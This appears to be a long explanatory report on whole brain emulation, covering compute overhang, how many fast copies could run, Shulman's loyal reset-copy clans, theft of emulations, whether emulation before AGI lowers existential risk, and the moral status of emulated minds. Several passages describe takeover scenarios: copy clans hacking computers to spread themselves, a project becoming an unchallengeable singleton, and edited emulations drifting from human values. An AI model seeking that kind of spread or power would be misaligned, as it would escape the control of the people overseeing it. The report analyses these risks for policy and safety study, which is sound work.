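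If the neuroscience is finished last, the computers needed for emulation will already exist. 80,000 Hours still expects some warning, because researchers will very likely emulate a worm before a human. But if they lack only a learning rule that brains share, finding it could let them emulate a worm, a fly and a mouse in quick succession, and the warning might last only as long as it takes to test those emulations. Sandberg says readers should take his predictions "with a great deal of salt", since his model mostly combines his own guesses, and he does not know how plausible the most extreme cases are.

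Eckersley and Sandberg preferred early arrival because slower processors would make the effects more gradual. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, likewise recommends doing the research as soon as possible, while limited computing power is still a natural barrier. Wiley reports a more general form of the argument from the workshop with Koene and Sandberg: people can deal with a dangerous technology more easily while it is at an early and manageable stage.

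Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They presumably meant that a stock of scans would let a varied group of people be emulated at the same time, so no single person's copies could dominate the digital world.

This advice is hard to combine with their first recommendation. If scans are ready before the neuroscience is, then neuroscience comes last, and the breakthrough may be sudden and come when there is already a large overhang. A stock of scans would also be expensive. djbinder estimates scanning one human brain would cost about $4 billion with an improved version of today's equipment, and the process destroys the brain. Nobody yet knows which molecules a scan has to record, so early scans might be useless.

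### The number of copies on the first day

The size of the overhang depends on two quantities. If C is the computing power available when the first emulation works, and c is what each copy needs, the number of copies that could run at once is

N = C / c

djbinder's memo estimates that each copy would need about 20,000 chips of the H100 class, a widely used type of AI processor. The chips have to hold several petabytes of information about the brain's synapses, and each has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The memo projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If every one of them ran emulations, there could be at most 2,000 copies.

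With ten times as many chips, there could be 20,000 copies. The memo's projections of the chip stock rise from 18 million at the end of 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow tenfold in under three years. But no project would get all the chips, because their owners use them for AI. With 1% of them, a project could run 20 copies today, or 200 with the larger stock.

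Each copy could also come to need less computing power. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post by Carl Shulman, quotes Hanson's expectation that engineers would easily find "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains" soon after the first success, and that further gains would be much harder. djbinder's estimate already includes some of these gains. A simple program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million chips, and most of the saving comes from updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. But the memo also cites an estimate that a computer could do the brain's cognitive work with roughly a thousandth of the processing that a detailed simulation takes, though nobody knows whether such a compressed program would still be the same person.

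| Chips needed per copy | Copies on 40 million chips | Copies on 400 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (memo's high estimate) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 (central estimate) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 (low estimate) | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 200 (a hundredfold saving) | 200,000 | 2 million |
| 20 (a thousandfold saving) | 2 million | 20 million |

The last two rows are the alarming ones, so it matters how quickly a project could reach them. Shulman writes in his post that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of skilled people, who would learn more as they worked. According to a later summary of the post, the project could start an intelligence explosion by copying its own engineers and running the copies faster than human speed.

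On today's numbers, this feedback would start slowly. Twenty copies running at five times human speed would do the work of 100 engineers, which adds little to a staff of thousands. But if the world had 400 million chips and each copy needed a hundredth of the computing power, 1% of those chips would run 20,000 copies, several times the original workforce. The feedback therefore becomes important only once the project, or some earlier AI, has greatly reduced the computing power emulation needs.

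### Why early copies would not be very fast

Salamon imagined emulations running a hundred or a thousand times faster than people. djbinder puts the ceiling on present hardware at about five times.

Up to that limit, running an emulation faster takes little extra hardware. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an emulation's speed requires about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. In djbinder's estimate, memory determines how many chips a copy needs, which leaves the chips with some spare processing power.

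The ceiling exists because the chips have to keep in step. The program calculates the brain's state every 100 microseconds of the emulation's own time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At N times human speed, a step can therefore last no longer than

100 / N microseconds

Each of the 20,000 chips simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to compute each step. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for exchanging signals with other chips. At ten times, it must finish within ten, which is too short for the calculation alone. Using more chips per copy would give each chip fewer neurons to simulate, but would reduce the number of copies. Beyond about 100 times human speed, extra chips stop helping because a step would be shorter than a message's round trip across the network.

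At this ceiling, 2,000 copies would do as much work as 10,000 people. If resets let them work around the clock, they would do as much as about 42,000 people working forty-hour weeks. That is the workforce of one large company, and running it would take every AI chip in the world. It could still be very powerful if all the copies were of an outstanding scientist or general, but it would be far smaller than the population Scientific American describes.

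### Clans of copies

A small number of copies might matter more than these figures suggest if they cooperated unusually well. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An operator would save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. Operators could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

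Most people would object to working on these terms, but some might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting last night's party, and others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman expects competition to favour those who are willing. Owners would profit from making more copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware. Even a slightly more productive group could then outbid the others for computers.

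Shulman's political argument is more worrying. Rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may change their minds. An operator could test an emulated guard exhaustively in staged situations, then replace it after each short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Its loyalty would never have time to change. Shulman imagines an army, a civil service and a police force of such copies, with perhaps one for every resident. They could uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

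He also thinks they could make war more likely. If a surprise attack would destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers, people would have a strong reason not to attack. But a group that regards its members as replaceable could accept the losses and rebuild with captured hardware.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that maintaining shared values has serious drawbacks and is less necessary than Shulman thinks. Loyalty tends to be strong within a team or a firm but much weaker within a nation. Evolution has already adapted people for loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. A group that keeps restarting from one saved mind also loses what its members learn, because there may be no easy way to merge the skills of copies that have specialised in different jobs. Property rights, contracts and trade already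 provide most of the benefits of cooperation. Emulations could even agree to the terms of their lives, including when they would end, before an operator created them. Hanson therefore expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, and sees no reason for one to take over the world.

His reply is convincing about markets, where a group that learns more slowly would eventually lose to its competitors, but weaker about a government already in power. Police do not need to be inventive, and a ruler may be glad to give up some productivity for a guarantee that they will obey. The extreme version, with one watcher for each resident, is far away, though. On current numbers, watching 10 million residents would take 200 billion chips, or 5,000 times the world's stock. A loyal palace guard of a few dozen, or a small circle of identical advisers who never leave or disagree, is a more realistic early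 danger.

Shulman also sees a possible benefit in emulations, which might make it possible to enforce treaties that would otherwise fail. Rival states could staff joint inspection teams with copies from both sides and reset them regularly so they could not carry military secrets home. States might need such treaties because a country that banned self-sacrificing copies could fall behind one that allowed them, and Shulman mentions that economies might double in size within weeks.

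### Changed values and unequal power

Resets keep an emulation's values fixed, but they also prevent it from gaining experience. Many operators would prefer copies that learn, and some would want to improve them. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Shulman expects most such experiments to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive. A firm that needed the productive changes to survive might accept some risk of insanity or altered values. After many rounds of this, the emulations might care about nothing that people today would recognise as worthwhile.

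An emulation's values could change even if nobody edited it. As 80,000 Hours notes, human motives might not survive in such a strange environment, and the original person may have had selfish or cruel motives to begin with. The memo also cites evidence from medicine, where fairly small chemical changes, such as those caused by antidepressants, alter how people process emotions. Making somebody far more intelligent would be a much larger intervention, and its side effects would be hard to predict.

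Shulman and *Uploading Brain into Computer* both recommend choosing carefully whom to emulate first. *Uploading* suggests someone of a suitable age, with no brain injury or mental disorder, who has experience in AI research and understands the dangers. This is sensible, but it controls only what the emulation is like at the start. It also assumes that a careful organisation makes the choice, which becomes less likely if several are racing.

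Another danger, according to 80,000 Hours, is that those in power could fix their values in place for a very long time, because digital people would not age or die. In the worst case, this could happen under a stable totalitarian government.

Even well-meaning emulations could leave everyone else with little influence. At first, copies would probably cost far more to run than human workers cost to employ, so wages would hardly change. The few companies and governments with 20,000 suitable chips to spare would have the advantage, because they could put their most trusted expert to work in dozens of places at once. If copies later became cheap, wages could fall below what a human being needs to live on, as Shulman expects, and people would depend on whatever property or public support they had.

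An early arrival might not be gentler in every way. Early emulations would be expensive, so they would change the economy more slowly than cheap ones, but fewer organisations could afford them. Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning about scans implies that the resulting small, uniform population would be less safe than a large and varied one.

### Theft and openness

Eckersley and Sandberg thought much of the danger depended on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can generally protect their processing time, but more likely to upset the balance of power between states if attackers can easily steal it. A clan of skilled copies could break into computers, run more copies there and use those copies to break into more computers.

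The risk may be greater if other forms of AI arrive first. A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a science-fiction forum thread about the paper, suggests that a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily.

It would be hard to steal enough computing power to run an early emulation. A copy needs some 20,000 closely connected chips, so a thief could not spread it across ordinary machines on the internet. If each step had to wait 50 milliseconds for a message to arrive, the copy would run about 500 times slower than a living brain. The thief would have to take over one of the largest data centres without its owner noticing. If a copy needed only 20 chips, the thief could use any of thousands of smaller sites. This supports the two men's preference for emulations to arrive early.

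A finished emulation could also be stolen. At 3.5 petabytes, the file would take about a month to transfer over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second. But a thief would have to succeed only once, and could instead bribe an employee to carry out the drives. Shulman expects the temptation to be unprecedented, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than any software is today. The thief could mistreat the emulated person or force them to work, perhaps in many copies.

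Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depended on computer security. They thought that open technology would be safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might be more dangerous if computers are inevitably insecure. They tentatively favoured the view that computers can be secured, and so recommended open scientific methods and free software. Openness probably appealed to them because no single group would then get far ahead of the rest.

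This recommendation conflicts most directly with the case for delay. Open research would give AI developers every functional model as soon as it worked, long before anyone could emulate a human. Openness might well be the better policy for a finished emulation, but a project that adopted it only at the end would probably also have to decide what to do with its partial results. It could keep the learning rules secret until the emulation was finished and then publish everything, if it trusted its staff to keep the secret that long.

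### Whether sooner is still safer

Eckersley and Sandberg's argument relied on slow computers. In more than half of the futures in Sandberg's main model, computing power was the last requirement to be met, so the first human emulation would have barely fitted on the largest machine a project could afford. Researchers today have nothing close to a scanner or a functional model for a human brain, but by djbinder's figures, enough chips already exist to run 2,000 copies. Computing power will therefore probably not come last, which was the gentlest case in Sandberg's table. It could still come last only if emulation needed much finer detail than djbinder assumes, such as the behaviour of individual proteins, and Sandberg thought emulation might not be feasible at all if it needed even finer detail than that.

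An earlier arrival would still mean a smaller overhang. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.4-fold a year, bringing emulation forward by a year would reduce the first-day maximum from, say, 20,000 copies to about 8,500, while bringing it forward by a month would reduce it to about 18,600. A month is closer to what a donor could hope for, and the gain in safety would be small.

The gain from hurrying also depends on how long computing keeps improving. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objects that in Sandberg's model the cost of computing nearly reaches a permanent floor by about 2040. With such a floor, delay after that date would add much less to the overhang. If Hanson is right to doubt it, each further year of delay makes a sudden arrival worse, and the argument for hurrying is stronger than Sandberg's model implies.

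Another problem for funders who want emulation sooner is that a smaller overhang helps only if the project succeeds. A project that stalled partway could still produce dangerous partial results, but would not make the arrival of emulations more gradual. Funders who take the danger of partial emulations seriously should therefore give the overhang little weight when deciding whether to fund research now, though anyone who thinks partial results are harmless and emulation is certain to come eventually has a good reason to prefer it sooner.

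The order would also matter in the one race Benson-Tilsen might accept, after another group had found the brain's dangerous algorithms. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he notes that the emulation project would then mainly have to fill in the human connectome, so scanning would come last. The winners would probably have one or two scanned people, many chips and no time to prepare anyone else, which is close to the situation Eckersley and Sandberg hoped to avoid.

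Governments could also make the arrival gradual without hurrying the research, by limiting how many copies anyone may run. This limit would be easiest to enforce at the start, when each copy needs 20,000 linked chips and only a few organisations own that many, and much harder once copies needed fewer chips. A delay would help if governments used it to write such rules and improve computer security. If they did neither, more chips would be available when the first emulation worked, and the world would be no better prepared.

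## Whether emulation before AGI would lower the total risk

The strongest case for funding emulation research is that, if AGI is coming anyway, emulation could reduce its danger enough to be worth the risks of emulation itself. An emulated person would start with human values, operators could test their behavior, and a team of emulated people might work out how to align AI faster than biological researchers could. Bostrom's main reply is that emulation would come before AGI without replacing it, so humanity would have to survive both.

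### What a copied person would bring

Salamon argues that it is difficult to give an AI safe goals. A very intelligent mind can rearrange the world to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill people. She compares designing a powerful AI that would leave human arrangements intact to threading a needle. An emulation avoids this design problem because it already has a person's goals. She also sees a drawback to emulations, which she illustrates with a picture of marching soldiers.

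Emulations would also be fairly familiar, so people could prepare many safety arrangements before the technology existed. Operators could test copies of a researcher in staged situations, as Shulman's imagined rulers would test their guards. Salamon thought an organisation of well-tested people in carefully defined roles could be more predictable than its individual members, though she acknowledged that moral objections might prevent anyone from building one.

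In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a related safeguard for making emulations more intelligent. A project would first apply each enhancement to a few copies, while a panel of unenhanced copies checked whether it had corrupted them. The remaining copies would receive the enhancement only once the panel was satisfied, and any corrupted copies would be excluded from important decisions. The procedure is sensible if the original person is trustworthy and the panel can recognise corruption in copies more intelligent than itself.

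### Four years that become four thousand

Developers in an arms race are tempted to skip safety work, because they fear that a rival will finish first. Salamon argues that emulation could relieve this pressure. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any other country. If an emulation project had a similar lead, and could run its researchers a thousand times faster than people, those researchers would experience

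4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

in which to design careful safety measures. Bostrom gives a more extreme example. A project with a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000 would have 50,000 years. If it used the six months to become a singleton, a single power that nobody could challenge, it could then give its researchers as long as they liked.

These figures depend on the speed-up. djbinder estimates that present hardware could run emulations at most about five times faster than human speed. At that speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of thinking, and a six-month lead gives two and a half. Twenty more years for alignment research would be extremely valuable, while two and a half would help much less. A project could also run copies in parallel. Twenty copies would provide 50 researcher-years in six months, but no single line of thought could last longer than two and a half years.

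Salamon counts it as an advantage that computers would seem slower to a fast emulation. She mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Faster chips would also speed up the emulations, so the AI programs they studied would not outpace them. The drawback is that experiments on those programs would also seem slower. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, a month-long training run would seem to last more than 80 years. Four thousand years would therefore be most useful for mathematics and philosophy, and much less useful for the trial and error that AI research relies on heavily.

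The project needs a lead over AI companies as well as over other emulation projects. A four-year lead over the next emulation team is of little use if an AI company is six months from building AGI.

### Davidad's proposal

The 2023 discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents uploading as a third way to make AGI safer, besides the usual options of slowing down AI and getting more alignment research done before AGI arrives. Davidad proposes uploading alignment researchers and running them faster. This resembles OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment researcher, but people might have better reason to trust a copy of a human than a language model.

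Davidad said this was the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. His hosts asked him to show how he arrived at the cost. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion microscopy enlarges it elevenfold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope can image about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the whole job takes

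1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

Spread over ten years, that comes to the 600,000 microscopes in his plan. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not counting research or staff.

Davidad estimates that using X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could reduce the cost of the equipment to about $3 billion. This assumes 300 X-ray stations at $10 million each, and that the stations become ten times faster. But X-rays mostly show the shapes of cells, so this method would work only if researchers could infer the membrane proteins from those shapes. To test whether they can, they would still need to use the slower method on samples from every region of the brain.

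Many objections concerned what the copies could do, since davidad does not expect them to be able to learn. In the comments, he said such copies might be enough if people can divide difficult thinking into many short pieces, an idea known as factored cognition, but he was very uncertain whether this is possible. He added that Yudkowsky considers copies that cannot learn useless for reducing extinction risk.

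Other commenters disagreed about whether even healthy copies that could learn would succeed. One thought a community of ordinary alignment researchers could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that they would spend the century choosing a plausible-sounding plan that didn't work, then build the AI and kill everyone. A third asked whether this assumed that they had to build AGI when their time ran out, and whether choosing only the most careful researchers would help.

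This disagreement matters more than the price of microscopes, because better equipment cannot resolve it. Extra time helps researchers who can recognise a mistaken plan, or who are willing to report that they have found no safe one. Other researchers would only reach the wrong answer sooner in calendar time. Selecting cautious people would make them more willing to report that they have found no safe plan, but would help less with mistakes that the whole field shares.

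A more political objection was that people might not follow the uploads' safety advice. One sceptic pointed out that not building powerful AGI is already a completely effective safety strategy, but not everyone will follow it, and saw no reason why everyone would follow advice from uploads either. Davidad himself no longer pursues uploading, partly because he does not think it would save the world even if researchers could simulate all the mechanisms of plasticity.

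### Two dangerous transitions

Supporters of emulation recognised early on that it would leave the question of AGI unresolved. Salamon says emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it faster. The world would then either build AGI or find a lasting way to stop AGI research.

A central objection from Bostrom is that developing emulation before AGI would probably put humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one. He expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulation, so AI would make emulations obsolete for nearly every purpose except preserving particular people, but emulations would not make AI obsolete.

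One can write the comparison as a formula. Let A be the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, if AGI arrives without emulation. Let E be the risk from emulation itself, and let A′ be the later risk from AGI in a world that has survived emulation. If emulation comes first, the total risk is

E + (1 − E) × A′

This is lower than A only if

A′ < (A − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI alone carries a 30% risk and emulation a 10% risk. Developing emulation first would then lower the total risk only if it reduced the later risk from AGI to below 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22%. If emulations halved the risk from AGI to 15%, the total would be 23.5%, which is lower than the 30% from AGI alone. If they reduced it only to 25%, the total would be 32.5%, which is higher.

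The table shows how high the later risk from AGI can be before developing emulation first raises the total risk. The last row uses the pessimistic estimate from the 2011 workshop.

| Risk from AGI alone | Emulation risk 5% | Emulation risk 10% | Emulation risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 0% | Impossible |
| 30% | 26.3% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| 86% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 82.5% |

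Somebody who puts AGI's risk at 10% and emulation's at 10% would need emulations to make AGI perfectly safe. Somebody who puts AGI's risk at 86% needs them to reduce it by less than two percentage points. The reduction needed is

E × (1 − A) / (1 − E)

which shrinks as A grows. The first transition is costly mainly because it could destroy a world that would have handled AGI well, and a pessimist thinks there are few such worlds to lose.

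### Bostrom's verdict

Bostrom thinks emulation would probably make the later transition to AGI safer, for three reasons. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to an AI in ability than biological people are, and so better able to control it. He gives this reason little weight because the gap could still be wide. If the emulations were somewhat more intelligent than ordinary people, they would manage the transition more competently. The leading project could use its lead to work on safety without interruption.

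The same abilities could make AGI more dangerous. In his exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes argued that biologically enhanced people would be better at both alignment research and building powerful AI, which would leave the world in a similar position. His argument applies at least as strongly to emulations, since an AI company could run copies of its best engineers. If this raised the later risk from 30% to 35%, the total in the example above would be 41.5%.

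In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that developing emulation first would probably reduce the risk of the AI transition, but that it is very unclear whether going through both an emulation transition and an AI transition would be safer than going through the AI transition alone. He thinks this order should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI. Even this conclusion assumes that emulation research produces emulations. In considering whether to promote the research, he also counts the risk that it would produce brain-inspired AI instead.

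He ends with four conditions under which promoting emulation is most attractive, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 27* also lists:

- One is very pessimistic about people solving the problem of controlling AI.
- One is not too worried about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, or a world with many competing powers.
- One expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes.
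- One wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The third condition is there because a push for emulation can change which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive at about the same time. The fourth is there because emulation needs many laborious steps, and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that it was at least 15 or 20 years away. Speeding it up would therefore matter mainly if AI also came late. Promoting emulation might suit someone who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but fears hastening AI before anyone can control it.

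80,000 Hours is also unsure whether accelerating emulation would be good overall, though it is reasonably confident that research on governing the technology could be important. It thinks research to accelerate emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Its agreement with Bostrom adds little independent support because it adapted its list of considerations from his chapter. It knew of nobody working full time on whether to pursue emulation, so the question has been studied much less than its importance justifies.

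### How far to trust a copied person

The risk from emulation itself, 10% in the example, depends largely on whether the copied person would be trustworthy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* questions the usual assumption that a copied person would be safer than an AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a human head, and djbinder expects them to put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI systems. djbinder adds that even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in an emulation's unusual circumstances.

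The argument about visibility is weaker than it sounds, because operators could also record every simulated neuron in an emulation. The difficulty with both brains and language models is interpreting the data. 80,000 Hours suggests that emulations may be easier to understand because people have so much experience with human minds. Bostrom partly agrees, but he points out that people can know a mind well without knowing how it will respond to being made more intelligent. A carefully designed AI might be understandable both before and after such a change, but companies do not design today's leading systems this way.

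Imperfect copying is a more serious problem. In *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace summarizes Bostrom's point that an emulation might need to be more accurate to preserve human values than to be economically useful. A project under pressure could therefore have a capable emulation before it had one with human values. djbinder suggests that uploading might produce somebody who is "effectively drunk or insane".

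Tests would probably reveal an insane copy quickly, but they would be less likely to reveal one that was slightly less scrupulous than the original, or whose character would change after ten years. This is a problem for the lead-time argument, which depends on emulated researchers staying sane and well-intentioned for far longer than anyone has ever lived. Regular resets would keep their values fixed but would also erase what they had learned.

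Choosing volunteers is another difficulty, because scanning destroys the brain. A commenter on davidad's proposal expected volunteers to be highly unusual people, and possibly dangerous fanatics. Others replied that sane people have gone on missions with death rates of at least 50%, and that somebody dying of cancer might volunteer with little to lose. The first commenter answered that the project would also need volunteers who could contribute to the research, which leaves an uncomfortably small group.

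Benson-Tilsen views the finished emulation much more favourably than djbinder does. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, he says it would amount to an "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI, in a sense". He thinks this justifies the gamble, even though the uploaded person would be cut off from the rest of humanity.

Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. Benson-Tilsen defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human" over long periods, so a copy that was permanently drunk or slowly losing its conscience would not qualify. He could accept everything djbinder says about flawed copies and still welcome a faithful one. They also disagree about what AI would be like without emulation. Benson-Tilsen expects it to kill everyone, so even an unreliable person would seem to him an improvement. djbinder expects AI developers to have done a great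 deal of alignment work, and compares the emulated person with an AI that benefited from that work.

### Which assumptions decide it

Whether emulation would lower the total risk depends most on how dangerous one thinks AGI is. Suppose that emulations might end the danger from AGI completely, perhaps by enforcing a lasting halt, but would otherwise leave it unchanged. If the risk from AGI is 30% and the risk from emulation is 10%, emulations would need about a 26% chance of ending the danger to justify building them first. If the risk from AGI is 86%, they would need less than a 2% chance. Numbers like these make it easy to understand why Benson-Tilsen is willing to accept the dangers of a true emulation.

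Doubts about the quality of the copies weaken the case for building emulations first. If likely flaws in the copying raise emulation's own risk from 10% to 25%, while AGI's risk stays at 30%, emulations would have to reduce the later risk to below 7%, despite being few and expensive. djbinder estimates that running one would take 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000, about 40 times the cost of a senior professional. AI systems would do most of the research more cheaply, so emulations would be worth using only where a project specifically needed a human.

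For that reason, djbinder thinks the case for emulation is strongest if governments have halted further AGI development after AI has become good enough to help build emulations but before it has become uncontrollable. Salamon considered a similar sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI produces emulations that then build a more sophisticated AGI. The halt would keep AI from outpacing the emulations, giving them time to work on alignment. djbinder makes the deliberately generous assumption that having emulations before such a halt broke down would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. But emulation would then depend on a political agreement that, while it lasts, protects people even without emulations.

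People who are pessimistic about present-day humanity could also favor improving biological intelligence instead of emulation. In his 2014 article, Bostrom suggests that doing this first may be the most attractive path, because more competent people would then handle the arrival of superintelligence. This would provide some of the benefit he sees in emulation without creating digital people who can be copied. Byrnes's objection still applies, since more intelligent people could also build AGI sooner.

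A donor can only slightly change the odds of which technology comes first. In the example where emulations halve AGI's risk, emulation first lowers the total risk from 30% to 23.5%, so a programme that made this order one percentage point more likely would reduce the overall risk by 0.065 points. If partial emulations from the same programme raised the risk by 0.1 points, the programme would do more harm than good. If AGI's risk were instead 86% and emulations would cut it to 60%, the total with emulation first would be 64%. The same programme would then reduce the overall risk by 0.22 points, which is more than the 0.1 points added by partial emulations. Two donors could therefore agree about the risk from partial emulations and the odds of emulation coming first, but reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how dangerous AGI is.

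## The moral status of emulated minds as a reason to wait

Researchers might also wrong the emulations they build. Safeguards such as staged tests, regular resets and the deletion of corrupted copies could make the technology safer for everybody else, but they would be crimes if done to a biological person. If emulations can suffer, each failed attempt to build one may hurt somebody, and operators could copy a working one thousands of times. Some philosophers therefore want the research to wait until scientists understand consciousness and suffering much better.

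### Why emulations are a hard case

Many people doubt that today's AI feels anything. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns against assuming that intelligence and consciousness go together. A system's abilities are some evidence of its intelligence, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT has any experiences. A language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing about pain, so it could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any.

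These doubts don't carry over easily to an emulation. We have reason to think it feels pain because researchers have copied a brain, the one kind of system known to have experiences, including whatever makes the original cry out. This applies even to an emulated mouse, which isn't very clever and can't talk. A sceptic has to hold either that the copy is inaccurate in some way that matters or that experience depends on living tissue. Mandelbaum takes the second possibility seriously, and nobody has ruled it out.

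Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, suggest that one could reasonably assign a chance of 50% or more to a human emulation being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance to its interests mattering as much as an ordinary person's. These figures are judgements, and someone who favours a biological theory of consciousness could reasonably go well below 50%, but going below 1% would require near certainty on a question that divides experts. Even a 1% chance of seriously harming a person is far higher than the risk the public accepts from airlines.

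### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Anders Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, and no easy way to prove it. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* recounts how he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing underfoot, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

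Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for acting under this uncertainty. An emulation "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence" (quoted in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*). If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail, unless there is some reason to think the program feels nothing.

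The principle is fairly easy to apply because it borrows existing standards. Laboratories face few restrictions on experiments on worms and insects, so emulating a fly would raise little difficulty. In the United Kingdom, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods, such as octopuses, needs a licence. If the same rule covered emulations, researchers would need a licence to emulate a zebrafish, which is a vertebrate, before they moved on to the mouse.

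Sandberg also gives examples of contrary evidence. If the program's electrical activity looks nothing like the living animal's, the program is not a close copy. If the activity resembles an epileptic seizure, the program is probably not conscious either, but he finds this case more worrying.

Early emulated mice will probably be faulty, and the principle applies differently to different faults. If a copy produces only noise, researchers can delete it without much thought. If a copy works almost perfectly but its pain neurons fire at the lightest touch, it corresponds to a mouse with a severe pain disorder, which a humane laboratory would treat or painlessly kill. A copy can therefore become more worrying as it improves, because a mind probably has to be fairly coherent before it can suffer from its remaining faults.

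*The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint about Eon's virtual fly, argues that emulation turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into a matter of measurement. Measurements could show whether a copy is in the same state as a living mouse in pain, but not whether the copy feels that state. The comparison would still help anyone applying Sandberg's principle. The Eon fly is a poor first case, since it largely lacked hormones and internal states such as hunger.

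Sandberg would let emulation experiments continue, and suggests using virtual painkillers, which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain and could work much better than real drugs. But an animal can also be frightened, or bored by a bare simulated cage. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that a designer could preserve pain's role in regulating behaviour without the suffering. A mouse that felt no pain would also behave differently from a real one, making it harder to check the emulation's accuracy.

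### Copies that nobody can cure

Researchers could not ethically handle a damaged human emulation the way a laboratory handles a sick mouse. Sandberg warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged people whom their makers would have a duty to care for. He argues that if it would be wrong to let the biological counterpart die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his concern that there could be many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources, contribute nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

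Caring for them could be ruinously expensive. At djbinder's estimate of $40,000 an hour, running one patient would cost about $350 million a year. The obvious alternative is to pause the patients and store their files until somebody can repair them, though Sandberg is unsure whether this would be permissible. It seems much better than deleting them or leaving them in distress, since a paused program presumably feels nothing. But somebody would have to preserve the files, perhaps for decades, and a company that went bankrupt could not do so.

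A comparison by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger explains why some people would rather not start this research. In a 2003 passage quoted in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer infants with mental disabilities and study their development. He hopes no ethics committee in a democracy would agree. He says the first conscious machines could be just like those infants, and nobody on the committee would represent them.

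The comparison is slightly unfair to emulation researchers, who would be trying to avoid the impairments. A closer parallel might be a fertility treatment that often produced severely disabled children. It would be wrong for doctors to offer it until animal trials had shown that they could make such outcomes rare.

### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His argument has four main premises:

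1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, especially if the increase could be dramatic and irreversible.
2. Conscious machines could cause such an increase. They might greatly outnumber people and suffer in ways that people could not recognise.
3. Nobody can currently calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals.
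4. It is unethical to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

Metzinger also wants more research on artificial suffering, which could justify lifting the ban early or extending it beyond 2050. He starts with four conditions he considers necessary for suffering. A being must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself so that it experiences the pain as its own, and have states it wants to end. It must also experience these states as simply real, without recognizing them as representations in its own mind.

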